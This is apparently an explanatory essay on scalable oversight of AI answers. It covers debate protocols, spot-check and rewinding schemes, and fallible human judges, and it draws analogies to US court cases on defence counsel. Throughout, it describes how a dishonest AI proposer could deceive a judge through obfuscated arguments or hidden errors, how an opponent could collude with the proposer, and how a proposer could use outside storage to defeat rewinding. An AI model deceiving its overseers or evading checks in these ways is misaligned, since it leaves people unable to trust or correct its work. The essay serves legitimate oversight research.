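The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. They could settle a dispute about a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps in 100 rounds, but an honest opponent would first have to know the state after 2⁹⁹ steps. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols they call doubly efficient. The honest side does little more work than the task requires, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either side.

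In the simplest version, the proposer writes out every step at once and the opponent names one it considers wrong. The judge reads only that step and whatever it depends on. This version uses cross-examination, which lets the judge read selected parts of the debate and all parties question separate copies of a debater. The copies can't communicate, so a debater that is making things up may contradict itself.

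Real people don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers also designed a version for judgements that vary. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. The debate runs as follows:

1. At each step, the proposer states how likely a person would be to say yes. It might give a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
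2. The two sides draw the answer at random with that probability. Each contributes part of the random number, so neither controls the result.
3. The opponent can stop the argument after any step, and should do so if the stated probability is wrong.
4. If the opponent stops it, the judge puts that one question to human raters many times. The proposer wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise the opponent wins. If the opponent never stops it, the answer at the last step stands.

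The joint draw solves a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. Suppose every study has a 1 in 4 chance of seeming flawed. A proposer who made the random choices alone could rig the review by declaring all the unfavourable studies flawed and all the favourable ones sound, even though each choice would be plausible by itself.

This opponent may let every step pass, but the proof relies on rewarding it for opposing the proposer. It wins only when the proposer loses, so it has a strong reason to stop a dishonest one. If it stops an honest proposer, it loses at least 49 times in 50.

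A true claim wins at least three-fifths of such debates and a false one at most two-fifths, so repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with the square of *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is, but not with the length of the argument. If the probability of a yes shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. When *K* grows as fast as the square root of the argument's length, or faster, the theorem doesn't guarantee any reduction in the number of answers needed.

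The number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With *K* equal to 1, the published formula gives 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, human answers to the disputed question. The constants in such proofs are rarely tuned for use, and a practical version would probably need far fewer.

The theorem covers arguments that a person could have checked by reading all of them very carefully. No person takes part once the system is in use. Users trust the proposer's output as long as the opponent doesn't object, so developers would have to keep the opponent running. The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, discard their critic after training.

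### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For a computation of *s* simple logical operations, log₂(*s*) + 3 bits are enough. The proposer writes down the result of every operation, and the opponent gives the number of an operation whose result is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, then the operation's claimed result and its two inputs, which take one bit each. For 1,048,576 operations, the judge reads 23 bits.

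The researchers extended this to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. After an ordinary debate, the proposer also writes out each step of the reasoning the judge would use to decide it, and the opponent points to a wrong step. The judge then checks that one step instead of doing all the reasoning itself. The number of bits it reads is at most proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

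Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits to decide a question a million bits long. That is close to the minimum for a question in which every bit can matter, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The number their method guarantees depends on how much reasoning the judge would otherwise have done. If that reasoning took a trillion operations, the judge would still read only 43 bits.

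Bits are a poor measure of human effort, though. One bit might record whether a proof is sound, but a person could need a day to check the proof. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers list more realistic debaters as an open problem.

### What the proofs assume

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, the right incentives, and at least one truthful side. In the halving example, much depends on each of these conditions.

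Suppose the opponent can't work out the intermediate calendars and guesses each time which half contains the mistake. Its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, the same as the judge's chance of finding the mistake with one random check. An opponent that chooses correctly 90% of the time reaches the mistake in only 35% of debates, and one that chooses correctly 99% of the time reaches it in 90%. The judge benefits because the opponent knows something about where the mistake is, and arguing against the proposer adds nothing without that knowledge.

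Irving and colleagues proposed using the same model for both sides, which makes them roughly equal, but one side may still gain from speaking first or last. To correct for this, they suggested holding two debates with the roles swapped, or giving one side extra points, as Go players do for whoever moves second. Equal ability doesn't help if both copies make the same mistake. An opponent that misreads request 700 the same way the proposer does will accept the wrong calendar, much as Elasky and colleagues' critics adopted the proposer's misreading of a problem.

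The guarantees also fail if the opponent doesn't want to win. An opponent that preferred the proposer to win could dispute a half with no mistake in it, and the judge, who checks only one step, would find that step correct and accept a false answer. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but rejected the idea because there is no independent test of honesty, and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. A helper whom the judge knew to be honest and competent could choose the step to check just as well as an opponent, but the argument for using an opponent is that the judge doesn't know any AI system to be both.

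The judge must also be right about the final step, and being right about most steps doesn't guarantee that. If the judge would make a mistake on 1% of the 1,024 calendar requests, or about ten, a dishonest proposer who knows which they are can put its error in one of them. A dishonest opponent can instead lead the judge to a correct step that the judge will wrongly reject. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for judgements that vary at random, but left open what happens when a judge is consistently wrong about some questions. The danger seems real, given how often the strongest judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study made logical errors after a debater had pointed out the flaw.

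All these guarantees concern the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not constrain everything an argument conveys, because a debater can still choose which true claims to make and how to frame them.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The remaining assumption is that lies are easier to refute than to tell. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges. They closed several loopholes in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that certainly contained a fatal error, yet one that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

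In a standard example, a number several hundred digits long is the product of two large primes, and the proposer claims that it is prime. The proposer divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its divisors, so the opponent knows that the proposer is wrong. But to find the false claim, the opponent would have to find the divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers this large. If the opponent has to guess, it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false claim in the first round, and it faces the same problem in the next.

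Here the opponent could win by showing the judge the result of the fast test, if the rules allowed it to make its own case. An opponent facing a long, flawed argument for a research plan might have no such shortcut. The judge also cannot reject every long argument in which nobody has found an error, because that would rule out sound arguments too.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded by changing the opponent's task from identifying the false claim to estimating the probability that each smaller claim is true. The proposer picks an estimate to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the prime example, the opponent can give each range a 99% chance of containing no divisor. A proposer that doesn't know where the divisor is can't tell which estimate to challenge, so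 hiding the error from both sides no longer helps it win.

The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, whose conclusions stay the same despite small errors in the estimates. The primality argument isn't stable. If the opponent raised each estimate from 99% to 100%, its conclusion would change from "not prime" to "prime", and neither side can assess such small differences. The guarantee therefore doesn't help with a true claim if every argument for it is unstable.

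The guarantee is also weaker than those for earlier protocols in two ways, as Li, Xun and colleagues explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). It holds on average over many questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. The opponent also has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way, which would make it hard to learn. This may partly explain why Guan and Hou had trouble training models to play this game.

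### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li and colleagues designed a protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. The proposer divides its claim into smaller claims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

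In their example, a statistical assumption is acceptable if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the proposer says that two-thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, at most half do, so the proposer has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers it counted as support, so checking one of these at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. If the proposer instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim could reverse the result, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The opponent can have this second argument thrown out.

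Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of moving from a false claim to another false one, so over *d* rounds

$$P(\text{the proposer's lie is exposed}) \ge \rho^{-d}$$

With ρ equal to 4 and three rounds, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so running it 200 times would expose the lie with a probability of about 96%. If each claim rested on 99 smaller ones, checking the whole bottom level would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, claims. The researchers also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can use substantially fewer than about ρ^*d* queries.

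The opponent in this protocol calculates some probabilities and makes random draws, without needing to know which claims are false. A trusted computer program could do this just as well where the calculation is practical. In their proof that no protocol can do better, Li and colleagues treat the opponent and the judge as a single honest checker. So for arguments that can withstand a few errors, the judge may need only a good way to choose what to check.

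A knowledgeable opponent is more valuable when an argument is fragile but its flaw can be found. For example, the claim that the calendar function works is false if the function fails in even one case, and random tests might miss that case.

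## Checking one AI's answer without an opponent

A judge who asks a single AI randomly chosen questions sometimes doesn't need an opponent, depending on how many false statements it takes to make the AI's conclusion wrong.

### Two questions about one contract

Suppose a company asks an AI system, the proposer, about a contract with 1,000 clauses. Only a lawyer's judgement can settle whether a clause is standard, and the company's lawyer has time to read only 300. The proposer reports how a careful lawyer would classify each clause and draws a conclusion from those classifications.

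Suppose the company treats a contract as routine if at least 900 clauses are standard, and the proposer reports 909. If the contract is not routine, at most 899 clauses are standard, so the proposer has misreported at least ten, or 1% of the total. The lawyer picks 300 clauses at random and compares them with the report. The chance of missing every misreported clause is at most

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.049$$

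so the checks expose a misreport with a probability of at least 95%. The length of the contract makes no difference. If it had 100,000 clauses and the proposer had misreported 1% of them, 300 checks would still be enough.

Now suppose the company asks whether any clause gives away its patents, and exactly one does. The proposer has to misreport only that clause. If the lawyer reads 300 clauses, she has a 30% chance of finding it, and she would have to read 950 for a 95% chance. An able opponent could point to the clause, so the lawyer would have to read only that one.

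### Holding the proposer to one report

Chen and colleagues developed the first case into a general method. They treat a task as a computation that sometimes asks an oracle a question, here the lawyer. The computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. A changed answer may lead to different questions later, for example by determining which appendix the lawyer reads next. Under this definition, those later answers count as wrong only if they are wrong for the new questions.

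Simple spot-checks have two weaknesses. A proposer that has not committed to a full report can adapt its answers to whatever the judge asks. The calculation from the answers to the conclusion may also be far longer than counting to 900, so the judge can't repeat it.

In one protocol, the proposer first sends checksums, which are strings calculated from all its questions and answers. Two different reports that are both close to the true one never have the same checksum, so the proposer can't switch between them later. The judge then uses a known procedure that reads only a few entries of a report and rejects it if it is far from every report that would support the conclusion. Finally, the judge asks the oracle the questions in those entries. Robustness guarantees that the true answers are far from any report supporting a false conclusion. The number of questions to the oracle grows roughly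 as *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of stages at which new questions depend on earlier answers.

Another version uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the whole report. The proposer sends the fingerprint and proves that it knows a matching report that leads to the claimed conclusion. The judge then picks 2/ε entries at random, and the proposer reveals them with evidence that they match the fingerprint. If ε is 1%, this takes 200 questions to the oracle, however many stages there are. The check misses a false conclusion at most about 13% of the time, and repeating it lowers the risk. The guarantee holds only if the proposer lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

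### When one question is enough

Chen and colleagues also found that the judge can check even a fragile conclusion if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *k* can agree at no more than *k* points, so a single false answer changes the polynomial almost everywhere.

The proposer commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point, asks the proposer for the value of each polynomial there, and queries the oracle once to check that the two values match. If there are a million questions and the oracle's polynomial has degree 100, a set of answers containing errors can pass this check at no more than 100 million points. If the judge picks from 2¹²⁸ points, the chance of missing the errors is at most about 3 in 10³¹.

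Human judgement does not have the form of such a polynomial. The random point will almost never correspond to a real question. For example, a lawyer can't say whether clause 17½ is standard, because there is no such clause. A database can be extended into a polynomial of this kind, but somebody the judge trusts would have to calculate the values between the real entries.

### Why no method works for every task

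Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method with a single proposer can check every computation of this kind efficiently. Chen and colleagues explain that the difficulty comes from conclusions that depend on every answer being right.

Two contracts might differ only in clause 612, which is harmless in one and gives away the patents in the other. A dishonest proposer with the second contract can send the same messages an honest proposer would send about the first. The judge can tell the contracts apart only by reading clause 612, so asking more or better questions about the report does not help. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız use an argument of this form in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026). They also note that the 2025 result holds even if dishonest proposers have limited computing power.

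The proof uses an oracle with random answers, so knowing 999 of them reveals nothing about the last. But real clauses refer to one another, so a lie about one may contradict the truth about another. Chen and colleagues leave open whether other regular patterns in an oracle's answers would let a judge check fragile conclusions.

### Saving and restoring the proposer

Hashing takes computing time, and its security rests on unproven assumptions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces hashes with rewinding, which a judge can do to a computer program but not to a person. Once the proposer has worked out its report, the judge saves the proposer's state, asks about clause 17, restores the saved state, and asks about clause 804. The proposer has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt one answer to the other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues'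 cross-examination used separate copies of a debater for a similar purpose.

The proposer also uses an error-correcting code to encode its report and the steps of its calculation, so the judge can check the calculation by reading a few symbols of the encoded text. The number of questions to the oracle is proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds even if the proposer has unlimited computing power.

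Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a simple program that guessed a digit from six of an image's non-blank pixels. Each computation took a vote among 256 to about 67 million such guesses and reported whether a majority favoured a particular digit. The judge queried the oracle only about 80 times, even for the largest vote. The protocol limited the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion.

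However, the task was extremely robust. A rough calculation suggests that about 76 queries, the median across all sizes, can give that level of certainty only if a false result would require at least 30% of the guesses to be wrong. In that case, at least 80% of the guesses must have been on the same side. A judge without a proposer could have followed the majority of 76 random guesses and been wrong less than once in ten million times. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and how many queries it needs, but the judge has little need for it when a simple vote works this well.

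The protocol saved the judge time only with more than about seven million guesses. At the largest size, the judge took an eighth as long as the whole computation would, but the proposer took about 60 times as long as the computation. The judge must also read the full description of the computation once beforehand.

Guan and colleagues say that the guarantee fails if the proposer has storage outside the state that the judge restores. An AI agent that can write files or send messages may have such storage, and could leave itself a note about the earlier questions. A judge using this method would have to cut off those channels.

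### Running the opponent yourself

In an appendix, Chiesa and colleagues prove that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be converted into a protocol with one proposer. They used this result to show that adding an opponent does not solve the problem of keeping confidential data from the judge. In the one-proposer protocol, the judge does the opponent's work, so the result does not imply that debate never needs an opponent.

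A sound debate protocol includes a strategy for the honest opponent that defeats any lying proposer. If that strategy is an efficient program, the judge can run it, send its objections to the proposer, and decide by the original rules. The proposer receives the same messages as before, so the protocol's guarantees still hold. But the judge's running time and number of oracle queries now include the opponent's.

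In the contract example, an opponent may have to read all 1,000 clauses to find the one about patents. A lawyer who takes over the opponent's job must do the same reading, so removing the opponent saves no work. The 2025 impossibility result implies that this work is unavoidable in general. If an opponent could expose every false claim with little work, the judge could run that opponent and check every computation with little work, which the result rules out.

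The extra work may be manageable in practice, because an AI opponent can predict how a lawyer would read each clause, which uses computing time instead of the lawyer's time. But the theorem assumes that the judge has a program that follows the honest strategy, and a trained AI system whose aims are uncertain may not be one. Debate is meant to get an untrusted system to do the same search by rewarding it for winning.

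Chiesa and colleagues also describe a method that needs neither an opponent nor the robustness condition. Whoever supplies the oracle's answers attaches a digital signature to each one. The proposer then proves that it holds a complete set of signed answers leading to its conclusion, and the judge needs to query the oracle only for the key that verifies the signatures.

This method works for fragile conclusions, so it could settle the question about the patents. But somebody has to read all 1,000 clauses and sign a judgement on each, because the proposer can't forge a lawyer's signature even though it can predict the lawyer's judgement. The judge doesn't have to repeat that work, but people still have to make just as many judgements. Signatures therefore suit laboratory measurements and database entries better than tasks where the goal is to save human attention.

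### When the judge makes mistakes

The protocols above treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, but lawyers sometimes misread clauses. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a single language model and may make mistakes when checking.

In this protocol, each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the model's claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, the model may claim that a conference schedule satisfies all *J* of its requirements. If the schedule violates any of them, checking one at random exposes the problem with a probability of at least 1/*J*. The person can also ask for explanations, but these add no evidence, however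 convincing they are. This rule addresses a weakness of ordinary consultancy, in which the adviser can steer the judge away from a flaw.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim can be kept to a chosen maximum, whatever the model outputs, if there are known upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. A true claim has to pass every check, so each extra check gives it another chance to be rejected.

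The table shows how serious this is in the contract example. It assumes that the lawyer makes 300 random checks and rejects the proposer's conclusion at the first discrepancy. It also assumes that when the conclusion is wrong, the proposer has misreported 1% of the clauses.

| How often a lawyer misreads a clause | Right conclusion accepted | Wrong conclusion accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 5% |
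| 1 time in 1,000 | 74% | 4% |
| 1 time in 100 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 time in 100, with a second lawyer confirming each discrepancy | 97% | 5% |

A lawyer who is right 99% of the time would reject 95% of correct conclusions. Tolerating a few discrepancies would not solve the problem, because the lawyer would have to distinguish a discrepancy rate of 1% from one of 2%. Doing that with 95% reliability takes roughly 1,500 checks, but the contract has fewer clauses than that.

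Asking a second lawyer to confirm each discrepancy works much better, and it adds only about three readings when the conclusion is right. It gives the proposer something like a right of reply, since one person's objection no longer decides the case. But the figures assume the two lawyers make independent mistakes. The second reading will not help if a clause is confusing enough to mislead both.

Breaking a review into small checks can also make each check easier. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). For the same total effort, five small random checks meet the targets for both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer, while multiplying the matrices again does not. The researchers assumed rather than measured how demanding each task would be.

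Checking an argument in small pieces can also hide context that a judge needs. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Similarly, a lawyer could misread clause 40 of a contract without seeing the definitions in clause 2.

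Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another on difficult science and general-knowledge problems. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. No people took part, so the simulations do not show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

### Which tasks tolerate a few wrong answers

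Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural condition when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. That is reasonable for a survey of opinions, but less so for a search for something rare, since one clause that gives away the company's patents matters however many ordinary clauses surround it.

The examples that motivate this research do not clearly meet the condition. Chen and colleagues describe a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so one bad passage can change the verdict. Guan and colleagues describe an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company has broken, a question that a single email could settle.

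Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random human error, but it does not help when one clause decides the outcome. If five lawyers read each of the 1,000 clauses and all five object to the one about patents, the proposer can reverse that majority by misreporting three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. With one lawyer per clause, the proposer would have to misreport one answer in 1,000, or 0.1%. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their suggestion into a theory.

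Conclusions based on many answers of similar weight are better candidates. Examples include the average quality of a long translation, the share of customer complaints about late deliveries, or an overall estimate from hundreds of medical studies when no single study has much influence. In training, the reward could depend on the share of a document's passages that are correct, instead of on whether all of them are.

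Even these tasks are robust only when the result is not close. If 900 clauses must be standard, the result can withstand 50 wrong answers when the true number is 950, but none when it is exactly 900. Chen and colleagues' definition requires robustness for every possible input, while Guan and colleagues require it only for the input at hand. A judge who does not know the true number can still reject any report with a narrow margin, much as Li and colleagues' debate protocol rejects fragile arguments.

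To estimate a simple average or the result of a lopsided vote, the judge could often take a random sample without consulting the AI. The AI is more useful when a long calculation combines the judgements, as in a statistical model that weighs hundreds of studies by quality. The judge can then check a few of the quality ratings while the protocol checks the calculation.

Software, mathematical proofs and security reviews usually fail the robustness condition because one missed case can make the whole conclusion false, as with the calendar function. Long chains of reasoning fail it for a similar reason when each step relies on the one before.

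Chen and colleagues' method also requires the judge to have a description of the computation, even if the judge is too slow to carry it out. A company may know exactly how it wants to classify a contract, but nobody has a step-by-step procedure for producing a good research idea. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI's work on tasks that people don't know how to do.

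## Why courts want opposing counsel

Courts decide many questions that nobody could write a procedure for answering, such as whether a witness is telling the truth. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather the evidence and present it to a neutral judge or jury, while in an inquisitorial one, the court directs the gathering of evidence. American criminal trials are adversarial and have the same basic structure as AI debate. The prosecution claims that the accused is guilty, just as a proposer claims that its answer is right, and a defence lawyer argues against the claim whether or not it is true.

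Several US Supreme Court cases concerned a trial or appeal that lacked part of this arrangement, so the justices had to explain what that part was for.

### Judging too soon

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, and the lawyer John Randall gave the best-known argument for opposing counsel in a 1958 report for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the country's law schools. They argued that someone who investigates a dispute alone needs a theory early on to help tell which facts matter, and usually settles on a familiar one. After that, he notices the facts that fit and pays less attention to the rest, even if he is honest and hard-working. Two advocates with different accounts keep the question open until the judge has heard both.

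For the calendar function, the familiar theory might be that the code is the usual test for overlapping bookings. A judge who decided that in the first ten seconds would read every line that way and would be unlikely to think of the enclosing booking. Fuller and Randall argued from experience and did not measure how often this happens.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar argument to closing speeches in *Herring v. New York* (1975). A judge without a jury had tried a man for attempted robbery. The accuser said he was outside his home at about six in the evening when the defendant asked him for money and, after he refused, swung a knife at him. The defendant's employer remembered seeing him at work at about 5:30. After the last witness, the defence lawyer asked to speak about the facts. The judge replied that a New York law let him decide whether to hear closing speeches, chose not to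 hear any, and found the defendant guilty.

The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the law denied the defendant the assistance of counsel. Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, accepted that a closing speech often leaves the judge's opinion unchanged. But he said it will sometimes "correct a premature misjudgment", and the judge can't tell when without hearing it. In this case, the lawyer might have pointed out that the only two prosecution witnesses contradicted each other. The accuser said that he and a police officer had found the defendant together at about 6:45. The officer said that they had separated at about 6:30, and that he next saw the accuser and the defendant an hour later, on opposite sides of a street.

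Stewart also rejected the idea that a trained judge needs argument less than a jury does. Jurors can make up for one another's mistakes, but a judge sitting alone has no colleagues to supply an opposing view.

Justice Rehnquist's dissent is a good defence of direct review. The judge had taken notes, heard every witness, and dismissed one of the charges. The defence lawyer had already made most of his points when he asked for a dismissal halfway through the trial. Rehnquist thought the missing speech could have made almost no difference. He also objected that Stewart's majority opinion let judges stop a speech that became repetitive, even though a judge who can't know in advance whether a speech will help can't know whether the rest of it will help either.

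Both justices could be right about the facts, because Stewart claimed only that argument sometimes changes a verdict. If it corrected one verdict in a hundred, it would have changed about one verdict per task in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, too few to distinguish from chance. A court that can imprison someone has good reason to hear argument in all hundred cases to correct that one verdict, but a company checking millions of routine answers might reasonably decide that doing the same costs too much.

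### How good the opponent has to be

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Cronic* (1984), the defendant's lawyer was badly outmatched. The government charged the defendant with directing a fraud in which more than $9.4 million in cheques passed between banks in Florida and Oklahoma to create false balances. His original lawyer withdrew shortly before the trial. The court appointed a young property lawyer who had never taken part in a jury trial and gave him 25 days to prepare, although the government had investigated for more than four and a half years. The jury convicted the defendant on 11 of 13 counts, and he received a 25-year sentence.

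An appeals court overturned the conviction because of these circumstances, without examining what the lawyer had done. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, and no justice dissented. It described the right to counsel as a right to require the prosecution's case to "survive the crucible of meaningful adversarial testing". But it also said that counsel matters because of its effect on whether the trial is fair and reliable. It said courts should presume that a trial was unfair only in extreme situations: the accused has no lawyer at a critical stage, the lawyer doesn't test the prosecution's case at all, or the circumstances are so bad that hardly any lawyer could have tested it. Otherwise the accused has to identify specific mistakes the lawyer made.

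The justices tolerated such an unequal contest partly because attacking a case can take much less work than building one. The investigators had already organised thousands of records, and the prosecution introduced only about 60 exhibits. Nobody disputed that the transfers had happened, so the only real question was whether the accused had intended to defraud anyone. His lawyer presented no evidence but established, by questioning the prosecution's witnesses, that the company at the centre of the scheme did real business and that no document showed the accused controlling it.

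An AI critic has the same advantage when one failed booking is enough to show that a function is wrong. But the advantage depends on the opponent knowing where to look. Twenty-five days may be plenty of time to dispute someone's intentions but far too little to find one forged record among thousands. The Supreme Court contrasted this case with one from 1932 in which the facts were seriously disputed and no lawyer was clearly responsible for the defence until the day of the trial.

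The opinion also limits the duty to object. A lawyer whose client has no honest defence doesn't have to invent one, and may harm the client by trying. If the client insists on a trial, the lawyer must still make the prosecution prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In many AI experiments, the opponent has to do more than this and argue that a particular rival answer is correct. A critic with a defence lawyer's duty could instead tell the judge that the proposer has tested only bookings that start or end during another booking. This would be true and useful even if the critic had not yet found a case that fails.

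### A lawyer who finds nothing to argue

In a criminal appeal, the conviction is the answer under review and the convicted person's lawyer is the critic. If the person is poor, the state provides the lawyer. Lawyers must not make frivolous arguments, so an appointed lawyer sometimes reads the whole record, finds nothing wrong, and has to tell the court so. These cases therefore involve a critic who is free to agree with the answer.

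In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anders v. California* (1967), the appointed lawyer studied the record of a marijuana conviction, consulted his client, and wrote to the court that the appeal had no merit. The state court refused to appoint another lawyer. It read the record itself and upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court held that the lawyer's conclusion alone was not enough. A lawyer may still conclude that an appeal has no merit, but must also send the court a brief identifying anything in the record that might arguably support the appeal. The court then examines the whole case. If it finds an arguable point, it must provide a lawyer to argue the appeal before it decides.

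Justice Stewart pointed out in dissent that a lawyer who could see an arguable point would not have called the appeal frivolous, so the requirement made sense only if judges assumed that appointed lawyers could not be trusted. This is a reasonable complaint about a profession with duties and a reputation to protect, but it has less force for AI oversight, which starts from the assumption that the judge doesn't know whether to trust the critic.

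Of these cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penson v. Ohio* (1988) comes closest to comparing an advocate with a judge's own review. A man sentenced to between 18 and 28 years appealed, and his lawyer certified finding no errors. The Ohio appeals court released the lawyer before reading the record and refused to appoint another. When the judges later read the record, along with briefs from two codefendants' lawyers, they called the certificate "highly questionable" and found several arguable claims. They overturned one conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury about one element of the offence. They upheld the others and concluded that the lack of a lawyer had not harmed the man.

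The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back by eight votes to one. It reasoned that the Ohio court's test could never show harm from the lack of a lawyer. If judges overturn a conviction without a lawyer's help, the appellant has lost nothing, and if they uphold it, they have by definition seen no good reason to overturn it. The codefendants' lawyers were not a substitute, because they worked for people whose interests might differ from the appellant's. The justices also noted that an appellant's lawyer can privately ask the trial lawyer about events the transcript leaves unclear, which judges can't do.

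Chief Justice Rehnquist, the only dissenter, thought the outcome showed that the safeguards had worked. He reasoned that the three men were in much the same position, that the other lawyers' briefs had drawn attention to the important arguments, and that the judges had corrected an error themselves. He rightly called it speculation to suppose that another lawyer would have achieved more, but it was equally speculative to suppose that another lawyer would have achieved nothing. Researchers who have programming problems with hidden tests can measure how much an unaided judge misses, whereas the Ohio judges had only their own opinion of their work.

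Twelve years later, in *Smith v. Robbins* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a weaker safeguard by five votes to four. Under California's new procedure, a lawyer who finds nothing to argue summarises the history of the case, with references to the record, and offers to write about any issue the appeals court chooses. The lawyer doesn't identify possible arguments or give an opinion of the appeal. The appeals court then reads the entire record. The majority held that a state's procedure was adequate if it reasonably ensured that the result would be related to the merits of the appeal.

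Justice Souter, dissenting, argued that a lawyer reading for a client looks for different things than a neutral reader does. The advocate is "primed to attack the conviction on any ground the record may reveal". If the advocate doesn't list the best available points, the judges have to look for them, which Souter considered an inquisitorial role. Thirteen retired California judges had told the Court that a staff lawyer typically did this search, and that the search might be more perfunctory without the defence lawyer's guidance. Souter added that prosecutors are unlikely to correct a defence lawyer who gives up too early.

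Robbins's case lends this argument some support. The appointed lawyer found nothing to argue, a supervising organisation approved the decision, and the state court examined the full record and agreed. Two federal courts later found two arguable issues, including whether the prison library had been adequate for Robbins to prepare his own defence. The majority replied that it was unclear how strong a point had to be for those courts to call it "arguable", so the issues may have been weak. If they were serious, all three earlier reviews had missed them, much as panels of AI judges can share a mistake.

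A Wisconsin rule went further than the *Anders* procedure by requiring lawyers to explain why each possible argument fails. According to the case text on FindLaw, dissenting state justices objected that this could turn a lawyer into the client's adversary. The US Supreme Court still upheld the rule in 1988.

| Procedure | What the lawyer gives the court | Who looks for errors afterwards | Supreme Court's decision |
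|---|---|---|---|
| California, before *Anders* | A statement that the appeal has no merit | The court | Inadequate |
| *Anders* | The points that come closest to supporting the appeal | The court, using those points | Adequate |
| Wisconsin | The same points, and why each one fails | The court, using both | Adequate |
| Ohio, in *Penson* | A statement that there are no errors | The court, with codefendants' briefs | Inadequate |
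| California, in *Robbins* | A summary of the case with references to the record | The court | Adequate |

The *Anders* brief suggests a useful compromise between a critic that may simply approve an answer and one that must always attack it. The critic can agree, but must first show what it considered. For the calendar function, it might report that the overlap test is the riskiest part, and that it tried bookings that start or end during another or touch it at the boundary. A judge is more likely to notice the missing case from that list than from "no errors found". The list also gives the judge some evidence that the critic did the work. The majority in *Penson* observed that writing out the reasons for an opinion can also change the writer's mind about a case that looked simple.

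Kenton and colleagues asked for something similar in one of their 2026 prompts, but from a critic that was not supposed to concede. A simple experiment could test whether a critic that can approve answers helps more when it has to list the possible faults it ruled out.

### Which reasons apply to an AI's answer

Many of the reasons for providing counsel have little to do with accuracy. The *Anders* decision relied heavily on equality: a rich person's lawyer would search the record for arguments, so a poor person should have the same help. In *Robbins*, Souter objected to judging procedures only by their results, because the American Constitution also protects the means of reaching them. In *Cronic*, the justices said that the accused can secure all their other rights through lawyers. An AI's answer has no rights or dignity to protect, so these reasons don't favor an opponent over a neutral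 critic that exposes as many errors at the same cost.

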